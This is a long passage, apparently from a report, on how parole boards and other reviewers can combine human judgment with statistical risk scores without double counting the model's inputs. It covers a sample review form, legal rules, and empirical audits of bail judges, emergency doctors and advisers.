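The question works only if the reviewer knows what information the model lacks, so the board should show her a list of the model's inputs. Doing this reduced error among the sales forecasters in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*.

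The wording also implies that some adjustment is due, and people already tend to adjust. Fildes and Goodwin (2007), in *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*, examined more than 60,000 forecasts at four British-based companies and found that staff had adjusted 75% of them. Many of the changes were tiny, as if the forecasters wanted to show that they were still doing their job. Small changes did little to improve accuracy and sometimes reduced it, while large ones tended to help. Fildes and Goodwin suggest that people need nerve to make a large change, so they do it only with good reason. A board should make "no adjustment" the default answer and ask reviewers to justify any change.

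### Hiding what the model has used

A board could go further and remove the model's inputs from the file. A reviewer who never learns the man's age, arrests or past offence can't consciously count them again.

Forensic scientists have long argued about a similar measure. In 2011 William Thompson, who studies how courts use scientific evidence, described the problem as a paradox, because a fingerprint examiner who knows that the suspect has confessed may be right more often yet make the court's verdict less reliable. Suppose the other evidence puts the odds of guilt at 0.05, a confession has a likelihood ratio of 20, and a match by an examiner who doesn't know of the confession has a ratio of 5. Jurors who hear of both should arrive at odds of 5, or a probability of 83%. But if the print is too smudged to judge, and the examiner calls it a match because of the confession, the correct odds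 are only 1, or 50%. The jurors still arrive at 83%, because they count the confession once directly and once through the examiner.

In 2008 Dan Krane and others proposed a remedy for DNA analysis, sequential unmasking, in which the analyst interprets the crime scene sample and records the result before seeing the suspect's profile. She learns other facts about the case only when the work requires them. Some examiners object that they need context, such as the surface a fingerprint came from. Supporters of blinding can accept that, because the surface helps an examiner read the print, whereas a confession bears on guilt without helping her read it.

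The parole model's inputs are harder to divide between model and reviewer, because the reviewer needs them to judge what the man's poor conduct means. Without them, she can only compare him with prisoners in general, and when the board applies her ratios for his conduct and the threat, it again gets the mistaken 51% instead of 37.5%. Hiding the inputs keeps her from counting his age and arrests directly, but she still counts them through his conduct and can't tell that she has.

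She also can't account for interactions between facts. Poor conduct was a warning sign in older men but not in young ones, so a reviewer who doesn't see a man's age can't tell whether his poor conduct is a warning sign.

Unmasking in stages avoids much of this. The reviewer first reads the material the model lacks and lists what matters. She then sees the model's inputs and gives each listed fact a ratio for men like this one. Full blinding makes most sense for a narrow task that doesn't require knowing the man's record, such as judging whether a threat is genuine.

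### Prompts, highlights and explanations

It takes less work to leave the file unchanged and remind people which factors the model doesn't use. Holstein, De-Arteaga and colleagues tested this with 664 people who predicted house prices (*Toward Supporting Perceptual Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration via Reflection on Unobservables*, 2022). Each person saw a model's prediction and eight features of the house. The model used five of these, but not the number of full bathrooms, the type of heating or a rating of the materials and finish. People practised on 12 houses, learning the true price after each, and then predicted 12 more without feedback. Some got no prompt, some were told at the start which features the model lacked, and some were told at the start and reminded with every house.

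| Prompt | How much closer people came to the true price than the model did |
|---|---|
| None | $17,466 |
| Once, at the start | $15,560 |
| At the start and with every house | $20,226 |

Neither kind of prompt improved accuracy significantly, and the single prompt made predictions worse among people with little experience of looking at houses for sale. Without constant reminders, many experienced people seemed to distrust the model and predict on their own, but with them they relied more on a combination of its prediction and the missing features. Reminders might do more for someone with a long file, because everyone here had only eight features to look at and even people without prompts learned to use the bathrooms and the materials rating.

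The heating shows how a prompt can encourage double counting. Heating predicts price well by itself, but adding it to the model improved accuracy by only 0.8%, compared with 6.2% for the materials rating and 4.6% for the bathrooms, because the other inputs already reflected most of the same information. Like poor conduct in prison, heating is a stand-in for inputs the model already has, yet the prompt listed all three features alike and suggested taking them into account. During practice, the prompts seem to have led less experienced people to use the heating. The effect disappeared in the later rounds, presumably because people had learned from the true prices that heating was little help. A parole board waits two years for such feedback, so its prompt should separate facts that add information beyond the model's inputs from facts that are only missing from the model.

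One participant assumed that the model's prediction reflected average bathrooms and materials, and adjusted from there. This method is nearly right, but the average should be for houses with the same model inputs, because newer houses may have better materials and the model has already used the year of construction.

A system can also show a few selected facts instead of a score. *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human–AI Decision-Making* (Guo and Spiess, 2026) simulates this with data on about 1,500 homes around Minneapolis. Choosing up to ten facts separately for each home cut the loss from wrong estimates by more than half, compared with showing the same facts for every home. It also worked better than showing all 43 facts, because a true but unrepresentative fact can mislead. The simulation had no human participants, and the algorithm in the paper's main model has access to everything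 that determines the right answer, which no parole model has.

This design gives the reviewer facts without a prediction, so she cannot count them twice, but she also loses the model's skill at weighing them. A display that puts "20%" next to a highlighted arrest record encourages double counting, because it draws her attention to a factor she should not adjust for.

Explanations of a score carry the same risk. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, prove that an explanation adds nothing for an ideal reader who already has the inputs and the prediction, because the system computes the explanation from them. An explanation could still help real readers use that information, but the paper cites a meta-analysis of AI-assisted decisions in which explanations brought no significant improvement. Reading that "earlier arrests raised this score" helps the parole reviewer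 if she takes it as a reason not to count the arrests again, but makes her judgment worse if she takes it as one more reason to worry.

### When several people review the same case

Several people often review the same file in turn. Suppose a caseworker doubles the man's odds because of the threat, which raises his probability from 20% to 33%, and writes only "33%" in the file. The prison psychologist also knows about the threat and doubles the odds again, which raises the probability to 50%. A board member does the same and reaches 67%. Each adjustment is reasonable on its own, but together they count the threat three times, and the man stays in prison because of a fact that should have raised his probability only to 33%.

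According to *Forecasting* (2020), a broad review of the field, one cause of damaging adjustments is that reviewers repeat what a computer's forecast already includes. When several reviewers adjust a forecast in turn, it also includes whatever earlier reviewers added, so a later reviewer may count the same factor again. Önkal, Gönül and Lawrence (2008) mention this danger in *Judgmental Adjustments of Previously Adjusted Forecasts* but do not test it directly. They studied whether people leave a forecast alone once they know that someone has already adjusted it.

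In their first experiment, 86 business students saw graphs of 18 invented share prices, each with a forecast for the following week. Half were told that the forecasts came straight from software, and half that an expert had adjusted them, although the numbers were identical. Both groups changed the forecasts about equally often (73% of the "original" ones and 72% of the "adjusted" ones).

In the second experiment, an expert really had adjusted the forecasts, and some of the 128 students also saw her reasons.

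| What students saw with the adjusted forecast | Share they changed again |
|---|---|
| Nothing else | 77% |
| The original forecast | 77% |
| The expert's reasons | 52% |
| The original forecast and the expert's reasons | 57% |

Reasons therefore did far more than a label to stop further changes. But the expert's adjustments had made the forecasts slightly less accurate, if anything, so her reasons led students to accept changes that hadn't helped. The students also had only a graph to go on, so they couldn't have adjusted twice for the same outside event, as the three parole staff did.

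The parole staff need a shared list that starts with the model's 20% and gives each fact one line, with its ratio, its source and the name of whoever entered it. If the psychologist thinks the threat deserves a ratio of 3, she replaces the caseworker's 2 with 3, and the probability becomes 43%. If she kept his 2 and multiplied by 3 as well, it would be 60%. The board can ask for her ratio before she sees the caseworker's, so that his reasons don't sway her.

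### A one-page review form

The form below lists these steps in order, filled in for the parole case. The reviewer completes the first two lines before she sees the score.

| Line | Entry |
|---|---|
| 1. Outcome and period | Arrest for a violent offence within two years of release |
| 2. Facts that stand out | Long arrest record, poor conduct in prison, verified threat last week |
| 3. Model probability and inputs | 20% (odds 0.25), from age, number of earlier arrests and most serious past offence |
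| 4. Errors in the inputs | None found |
| 5. Facts from line 2 that are inputs | Arrest record, so no adjustment |
| 6. New evidence, with its ratio among men with the same inputs | Threat: 2, range 1.5 to 3 (reviewer's estimate). Conduct: 1.2 (board's records for men with the same score) |
| 7. Overlap between the new facts | None found; the misconduct reports predate the threat |
| 8. Adjusted probability | 0.25 × 2 × 1.2 = 0.6, or 37.5%, range 31% to 47% |
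| 9. Decision threshold | 45%; nothing unusual about costs or desert |
| 10. What would change the decision | A ratio above 2.7 for the threat |
| 11. Decision | Release, unless further inquiry puts the threat above 2.7 |

The central estimate of 37.5% supports release, but the range on line 8 crosses the threshold. The decision depends on how serious the threat is, which the central estimate alone would not have shown. The board should spend its time on that question and not on the arrest record.

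On line 6, the reviewer makes small judgments instead of one large one. *Forecasting* cites an experiment in which breaking an adjustment into easier tasks improved accuracy, and another in which people made better adjustments when they had a database of past outcomes in similar circumstances. A board could supply such a database for common facts like prison conduct.

Line 9 keeps the consequences of a mistake out of the probability estimate. At the retailer that Fildes and Goodwin studied, upward adjustments more than doubled the average error, from 32% to 65%. The forecasters were often estimating how much stock the shop needed to avoid running out, and calling this a forecast of demand. A board member who writes 50% because a mistaken release would be terrible is likewise letting the consequences of a mistake change the estimate.

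The form won't help if nobody fills it in properly. In Fildes and Goodwin's survey of forecasters, 69% of companies claimed to record the reasons for adjustments, but none of the four companies the researchers observed did so effectively.

### What the rules require

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for banks, comes closest to a rule about overlap. Its framework lets banks use statistical models to rate borrowers. When a bank combines a model's results with human judgment, the judgment must consider all relevant and material information that the model did not. The bank must also have written guidance on how to combine the two, but the Committee leaves the method to the bank and does not tell reviewers to avoid reconsidering the model's inputs.

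In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a risk score when sentencing, but not to let it determine the sentence. A judge must explain which other factors independently support the decision. The judge could cite the defendant's criminal record, even though such risk scores also use it. The court's test doesn't require judges to say whether they are citing the record as a sign of risk or as grounds for blame.

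Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, which include some tools that law-enforcement bodies use to assess the risk of reoffending. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, watch for over-reliance on it, and override it. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, published by the National Law Review in July 2026, reports that the EU has postponed them to December 2, 2027 for uses such as assessing reoffending risk, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. Article 14 gives no method for combining a person's judgment with the system's output. A reviewer could understand the parole model, feel free to override it, and still double the man's odds because of arrests the model had already counted.

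## Testing whether reviewers improve on the model

Reviewers can follow every step of the review form and still not improve on the model's predictions if their ratios are wrong or their concerns are unrelated to violence. To test whether they improve on the model, a board needs the model's probability for each past case, the reviewer's rating from before the decision, and a record of what the man did afterwards.

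### Predicting outcomes from the score and the rating

The simplest test is a logistic regression, which finds the weights that best predict a yes-or-no outcome from several numbers at once. The board fits this equation to its past cases:

log-odds of a violent arrest = *a* + *b* × model's log-odds + *c* × reviewer's rating

Once the board has the model's probability, the rating helps to predict violence if *c* is clearly above zero, but not if *c* is near zero.

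For the same 500 men at 20%, a worry is rated 1 and no worry 0. The odds of a violent arrest were 0.39 for the 150 men who worried a reviewer and 0.20 for the other 350. The ratio of these odds is 1.96, and *c* is its natural logarithm, 0.67. (The likelihood ratio of a worry was only 1.56 because it compares the odds of 0.39 with the whole group's odds of 0.25.) The 95% range for the 1.96 runs from 1.2 to 3.1, so chance is an unlikely explanation. With only one score, the regression adds nothing to what the table shows, but it can also use men with all the other scores.

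If reviewers give probabilities, the board replaces the rating with their log-odds. The fitted weights then show which pooling formula suits these reviewers. The last column applies each set of weights to a man for whom the model's probability is 20% and the reviewer's is 40%.

| Weight on the model, *b* | Weight on the reviewer, *c* | What the weights suggest | Combined probability |
|---|---|---|---|
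| 1 | 0 | The reviewer adds nothing | 20% |
| 0 | 1 | The reviewer has already used the model's evidence well | 40% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | Averaging the log-odds works best | 29% |
| 1 | 1 | The two have separate evidence | 60% |

(*a* is 2.2 in the last row, which removes the second count of the base rate, and 0 in the others.) Real weights will fall in between, and the board can use them as they are, without working out the overlap by hand.

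*c* can be positive even when reviewers use only the model's inputs. Suppose again that the model predicts 20% for everyone, although the true rate is 21% for men under 50 and 11% for older men. A reviewer who rates older men as lower risk will improve on the score using only age, which is one of those inputs. To find out whether reviewers have information beyond the inputs, the board has to compare men with the same inputs, not just the same score.

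### Comparing cases with identical inputs

Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023) devised such a test in *Auditing for Human Expertise* and tried it on emergency-room doctors deciding whether to admit patients with acute bleeding in the digestive tract. A standard risk score, the Glasgow-Blatchford Score, uses nine inputs, including blood pressure, pulse and haemoglobin. Doctors can also learn things the score omits, such as whether the patient takes blood thinners.

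Suppose doctors admitted one of two patients with identical inputs and sent the other home, and only one of the two needed hospital care. If the doctors had only the nine inputs to go on, they were as likely to have admitted the wrong patient as the right one. Alur and colleagues therefore matched patients in pairs and counted how often swapping the two decisions would have made the doctors' record worse, and how often better. In most pairs, both patients had the same decision or the same outcome, so a swap would not change the record.

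| Pairs | Swaps that make the record worse | Swaps that make it better | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 1 | 0.061 |
| 250 | 12 | 1 | 0.003 |
| 500 | 21 | 2 | below 0.001 |
| 1,000 | 42 | 2 | below 0.001 |

The data cover 3,617 patients at three hospitals between 2014 and 2018. A patient counted as needing care if they had urgent treatment to stop the bleeding, died within 30 days, or went home and came back within 30 days. Of the first 1,000 pairs, 44 matter for the test, and in 42 of those the doctors had admitted the patient who needed care. The *p*-value is the chance of a record at least this good if the doctors used only the nine inputs. They must have used something else as well, so no model built on those inputs alone can capture everything they know.

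The test needs matching cases, but most cases are nearly unique. *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making*, by the same team, divides 2,893 of these patients into 669 groups, most with only a few people, so that everyone in a group has identical inputs. Pairing patients who are only similar gives more pairs, but the differences between them can then look like a doctor's extra knowledge.

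The later paper sorts patients into groups within which no model of a chosen type can predict who is at higher risk. For decision trees with at most three levels of splits, seven groups were enough. If doctors' decisions still correlate with outcomes within a group, the doctors are adding something that no such tree could, and the researchers found that they were. But the comparison depends on the type of model. A doctor who beats every small tree might have extra information, or she might be using the same inputs in a way that small trees can't.

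The same paper proves that, within a perfectly sorted group, using the expert's judgment reduces the squared error by at least four times the square of the judgment's covariance with the outcome. For the 500 men, the covariance between worry and violent arrest is 0.024, so the reduction must be at least 0.0023. The actual reduction is 0.0027, from 0.160 to 0.157. A worry that raises a man's probability of violent arrest from 20% to 28% therefore reduces the average error by less than 2%, and a board that looked only at overall accuracy could easily miss the improvement.

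### Knowing more and deciding better

The doctors in Alur and colleagues' study had extra information, but simple rules based on the score made fewer mistakes.

| Who is admitted | Share admitted | Correct decisions | Patients needing care who were admitted | Other patients sent home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors' choice | 86% | 55% | 99% | 24% |
| Everyone with a score above 1 | 80% | 60% | 98% | 33% |
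| Everyone with a score above 7 | 40% | 79% | 73% | 84% |

The last rule is by far the most accurate, but it would send home more than a quarter of the patients who need care. About 42% of patients needed care, so among 1,000 patients the rule would miss about 113, compared with 4 for the doctors. It would also avoid about 350 needless admissions. The rule is the better policy only if missing a patient is less than about three times as bad as admitting one needlessly, which few doctors would accept.

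A reviewer's accuracy does not show whether she adds information to the model's prediction. A parole reviewer who copies the model's probability onto her form is exactly as accurate as the model and adds nothing. A reviewer who worries only about verified threats adds a fact the model lacks, even though she would be a very poor substitute for it because she will miss 94% of the men who are later arrested for a violent offense.

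### Outcomes the board never sees

A parole board learns the outcomes of only the men it releases. Suppose reviewers were worried about 150 of the 500 men, and the board denied parole to the 50 who worried them most.

| Men at 20% | Number | Violent arrests if released | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worrying, refused | 50 | 22 | 44% |
| Worrying, released | 100 | 20 | 20% |
| Not worrying, released | 350 | 58 | 17% |

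The first row never appears in the records. An auditor who has only the other two will find that the rate of violent arrest is 20% with a worry and 17% without, and may decide that worries are hardly worth recording. In fact, 28% of the men reviewers worried about would have had a violent arrest. Reviewers' strongest worries will look less useful the better the board is at acting on them.

This was much less of a problem with the bleeding patients, because another specialist usually decided whether an admitted patient needed urgent treatment, and the hospitals could see whether patients who had gone home came back. A parole board can partly solve the problem by having reviewers rate men it will release regardless of the rating, such as those whose predicted probability is 3%. The board can then see the outcome for every man in that group, though a reviewer's worry may mean something different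 for men at 20%.

### Sixty-two bail judges

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, used court scheduling to work around missing outcomes. They studied 37,855 bail decisions by 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020. An algorithm scored each defendant's risk of missing court or being arrested again before trial, and recommended release or detention. Judges overrode it in 18% of cases, including more than half of those where it recommended detention.

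Which judge a defendant gets depends on the shift, so within a shift the judges see people with the same average risk. Some judges release nearly everyone and others release far fewer. The researchers plotted each judge's release rate against the share of her released defendants who then committed misconduct, and extended the line to a release rate of 100%. This gave an estimated misconduct rate of 14.7% if the court released everyone. They then repeated the calculation using only defendants below a given risk score. For the 80% or so whom the algorithm would release, the estimate was 13.8%.

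Repeating this at other cut-offs shows how the algorithm would perform at any release rate. The researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at her own release rate, so a judge isn't marked down simply for preferring to detain more people. But if she releases 80% of defendants and 16% of those commit misconduct, she has chosen worse than the algorithm, because the misconduct rate among the 80% it would release is about two percentage points lower.

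On this measure, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and 69% did worse than if they had released the same number of people at random. The average judge raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points. The remaining 10% beat the algorithm. Misconduct among the people the judges released was 15.9%, higher than the 14.7% estimated for everyone. (Releasing everyone would still mean slightly more misconduct in total, about 15 cases per 100 defendants instead of 13.)

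The estimates depend on extending the lines correctly, but many judges release nearly all low-risk defendants, so the lines don't have to extend far. When the researchers extended them only to the most lenient judge and assumed the best or worst about everyone else, at least 87% of judges still did worse. The figures for individual judges are much less certain, but judges who did badly in the first half of their cases tended to do badly in the second, with a correlation of 0.64 after allowing for chance.

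The good judges did not override the algorithm less often, and they were no more experienced. Neither their politics nor a law degree made a clear difference, but former police officers were less likely to be among them. Good and weaker judges used the algorithm's inputs in much the same way. Among defendants with the same detailed score, both groups were 13 to 15 points less likely to release someone who was already on probation or parole, although the score already accounts for that status. This looks like double counting, but it seems to have done limited harm. The weaker judges raised misconduct by 3.5 points, and their predictable use of the inputs explains only about 0.7 points of that increase.

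Most of the difference therefore seems to come from facts outside the score. The weaker judges were harsher on people with no telephone number or an out-of-state address, although these facts did little to predict misconduct. They were also more easily swayed by news. After a different defendant was arrested for a serious violent crime while on bail, the weaker judges' release rate fell by 5.6 points over the next four shifts, but the better judges' rate hardly changed. In a survey, the better judges said they gave more weight to mental health, drug use and money, and the weaker ones to demographic factors such as race. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, treats the evidence about the better judges as only suggestive because there were 62 judges in all.

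In the same comparison, the emergency-room doctors were about as accurate as the score at a similar admission rate. They admitted 86% of patients and were right 55% of the time, while admitting everyone with a score above 0 would mean admitting 88% and being right 53% of the time. The doctors looked much less accurate than the stricter rules mainly because they admitted more people. But they only about matched the score despite having extra information, so they probably used the nine inputs less well than the score does.

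### When the decision changes the outcome

If a reviewer's worry leads to closer supervision that keeps a man out of trouble, the worry looks mistaken. A clinician's correct adjustment can also look mistaken when it leads to extra care that prevents the predicted outcome. In other settings, the purpose of the decision is to change the outcome.

Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues (2025), in *Discretion in the Loop*, studied college advisers at Georgia State University who worked with an early-warning system for students at risk. In a randomised trial, 520 students got this intensive advising and 517 got the usual advising. The programme raised grades and, after six years, the graduation rate. The trial is good evidence for the programme as a whole, but it did not separate the effect of the advisers' judgment from the effect of the algorithm's warnings.

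Schechtman and colleagues adapted Alur and colleagues' test to look for the advisers' contribution. Using 3,507 meetings with 424 students, they paired students with similar records at enrolment and checked whether 20 kinds of advice were associated with later results. Five kinds were, after a correction for the number of tests. The researchers call the advice of these five kinds "potentially" expert, and it made up 67% of all the advice given.

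| Advice | Result in that term or the next |
|---|---|
| Draw up a degree plan | High grades more likely |
| Make an appointment | High grades less likely |
| Correct the course schedule | High grades less likely |
| Deal with slow progress towards the degree | High grades less likely |
| Follow a recommended schedule | More likely to stay enrolled |

The caution is necessary because students who ask for help with next term's schedule may already be planning to stay. Advice to correct a schedule might lower grades, or advisers might give it to students who are already struggling. Schechtman and colleagues prove that data on students' records, advice and results cannot settle such questions alone, because different causes can produce identical figures. The advisers' notes do record facts an algorithm would lack, such as a medical condition that kept a student from walking between distant classrooms.

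The researchers didn't have the early-warning system's risk predictions, so they matched students on what the university knew at enrolment. An adviser who reacted to last term's poor grades would therefore appear to improve on the system, even though the system may have used those grades too. A cleaner design would randomly assign students to advice based on the system alone or to advice that an adviser can change.

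### Aims other than accuracy

Bail judges in the city that Angelova and colleagues studied may legally consider only the risk of misconduct, but the researchers still checked whether the weaker judges might be pursuing other goals. When they weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society, 91% of judges did worse than the algorithm. Judges who chose more accurately tended to produce smaller racial gaps, so concern for fairness is unlikely to explain the weaker judges' results.

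A parole board's votes are harder to audit because some of them may rest on what the prisoner deserves. Comparing members at the same release rate corrects for a member who is strict with everybody, but not for one who refuses low-risk men because their crimes were grave. She has to release riskier men to reach the same rate, so she will look like a poor judge of risk even if she judges it well. The board should therefore test the probability or worry she recorded, not her vote.

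Recommendations can also change reviewers' votes without changing their beliefs. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, compared bail cases with and without a recommendation to the judge. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases. The results fit the idea that a recommendation changes the consequences a judge expects from a decision, for instance because she expects less blame if a release goes wrong. A judge who follows the algorithm may therefore still disagree with it about the risk.

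### Earlier evidence on people and formulas

Psychologists have compared human and statistical prediction since Paul Meehl's 1954 book. In 2000 William Grove and others combined 136 studies from medicine and psychology. Statistical methods were about 10% more accurate on average, and people were substantially better in only 6–16% of the studies, depending on the analysis. People did relatively worse when they had interviewed the person they were assessing. A 2013 meta-analysis of hiring and college admissions by Nathan Kuncel and others found that combining the same kinds of data by formula rather than by judgment improved predictions of job performance by more than 50%.

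These comparisons are a good reason to let a formula weigh the facts it has. But they mostly test whether a person or a formula predicts better, not whether the person's judgment would improve the formula's prediction. The bleeding study shows how someone can predict less accurately than a formula and still improve its prediction.

Overrides of offender risk scores come closer to that question. *Betting Against the Odds* (Frechette and Lussier, 2021) reviews about 20 studies of tools that let staff move an offender to a higher or lower risk category. Staff moved 6.5% to 16.5% of adults in general samples, usually upwards. In one sample of sex offenders, staff changed about half the categories, nearly always upwards. The largest test in the review covers 38,689 people in Ontario. The score had an AUC of 0.740, while the override had an AUC of 0.456, slightly worse than chance. A much smaller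 study, with only 19 overrides, found that they helped.

The Ontario figure may understate how well staff judged risk, because they can't raise anyone who is already in the top category. Suppose 500 people with low scores reoffend at a rate of 10%, and 500 with high scores at 50%. Staff raise 50 of the low scorers, and 10 of them (20%) reoffend. Staff picked out riskier people, since only 9% of the other low scorers reoffend. But the rate among everyone who wasn't raised is 31%, because that group includes all the high scorers, so the overrides look mistaken when the two groups are compared. As with the Oregon clinicians' adjustments, the fair comparison is between people who started with the same score.

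Frechette and Lussier studied 15,744 offenders in Quebec and concluded that staff there use overrides when the score doesn't match how they think the person should be managed. An officer who raises a man's category to get him more supervision may not be disputing his score.

In Allegheny County, a computer fault made some of the inputs to the child-protection score wrong, so screeners saw scores that were too high or too low. Maria De-Arteaga and others reported in 2020 that screeners were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even when an override needed a supervisor's approval. The screeners didn't know about the fault, so they must have noticed that the scores didn't fit what they had heard or read. The study is good evidence that people can catch wrong scores, but not that they improve on correct ones.

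Cheng and colleagues found that the gap between the shares of Black and white children investigated would have been 20% if the county had followed the score alone, and that the screeners reduced it to 9%. The screeners considered the whole family situation and made allowances for what they saw as the tool's limits. A smaller gap may be valuable in itself, but it isn't evidence that the screeners predicted harm better than the score did.

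### Why the results differ

Some of the disagreement arises because the studies tested different things. Alur and colleagues tested whether doctors had any extra information, while Angelova and colleagues tested whether judges chose better than an algorithm. Reviewers could have extra information and still not choose better than an algorithm.

The evidence available to reviewers also matters. An emergency-room doctor can examine the patient and ask about his medicines. College advisers talk to students over several years. The bail judges usually decided from a written report before a hearing that lasted less than five minutes, and they hardly ever questioned the defendant. Most of that report was the algorithm's inputs and scores, so the judges had little new evidence. The radiologists had the same image that the AI used as its main source, though the patient's history helped them slightly.

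But more information is not enough for reviewers to improve on the model. All the bail judges got the same kind of report, and only a few used it well. Grove's interviewers had more information than the formula and did worse. A board that wants its reviewers to add something should give them facts the model lacks, then check which of those facts predict the outcome.

### How many cases an audit needs

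The number of known outcomes needed depends mostly on how informative the reviewers are. The table shows how many are needed for an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the usual 5% significance level, assuming that the model gives every man a 20% probability and that reviewers worry about 30% of them.

| True likelihood ratio of a worry | Men needed | Violent arrests among them |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 3,300 | 660 |
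| 1.5 | 630 | 130 |
| 2 | 200 | 40 |
| 3 | 70 | 14 |

Rarer outcomes need more cases. If the rate of violent arrest is 10%, detecting a ratio of 1.5 takes about 1,100 men. Rare judgments need even more. A verified threat has a ratio of 2, but only 3.6% of men with a predicted probability of 20% have made one, so the board would need about 2,600 such men. Comparing matched pairs can also require many cases, since only 44 of Alur and colleagues' first 1,000 pairs provided any information.

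For most boards, a reasonable plan is to collect at least 600 outcomes and test all the reviewers together before judging any one of them. With ratings of 100 men, a board can show that a reviewer is useful only if her ratio is well above 2. If it tests 20 reviewers separately at the 5% level, it should expect one to pass or fail by luck. Each outcome takes two years, so the board should start recording ratings long before it needs the answer.

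### What to do with reviewers who add nothing

A board should first check that it has enough cases. If the plausible range for a worry's ratio runs from 0.8 to 2.5, the board can't yet tell whether the reviewer adds anything. If it runs from 0.9 to 1.1, her worries don't help predict violence, and the board should stop adjusting the probability for them.

If a reviewer's ratings add information but her decisions are worse than the model's, the board should keep her ratings and use the fitted equation to combine them with the model's probability. She may notice what matters but misjudge how much it matters, and the equation replaces only her weighting.

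Reviewers whose ratings add nothing to the model's prediction can still check its inputs for errors and find out whether a threat is genuine. An audit of their overall ratings doesn't test how well they do these tasks. Training may also improve their ratings if it focuses on their mistakes. The weaker bail judges gave weight to missing telephone numbers and to other people's crimes. A board could tell its reviewers to ignore such factors, then measure whether their ratings improve.

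Angelova and colleagues suggest that no single rule on overrides will suit everyone, because strict limits would help most judges but hold back the best. A board could let reviewers with a proven record adjust the probability freely, and require the others to cite a verified fact that the model lacks. Alur and colleagues warn against treating a failed test as a recommendation to automate the decision, since there can be other reasons to keep a person in charge. The board should also keep recording the ratings it no longer uses, so it can tell if a reviewer improves or if a change to the model gives her something new to add.
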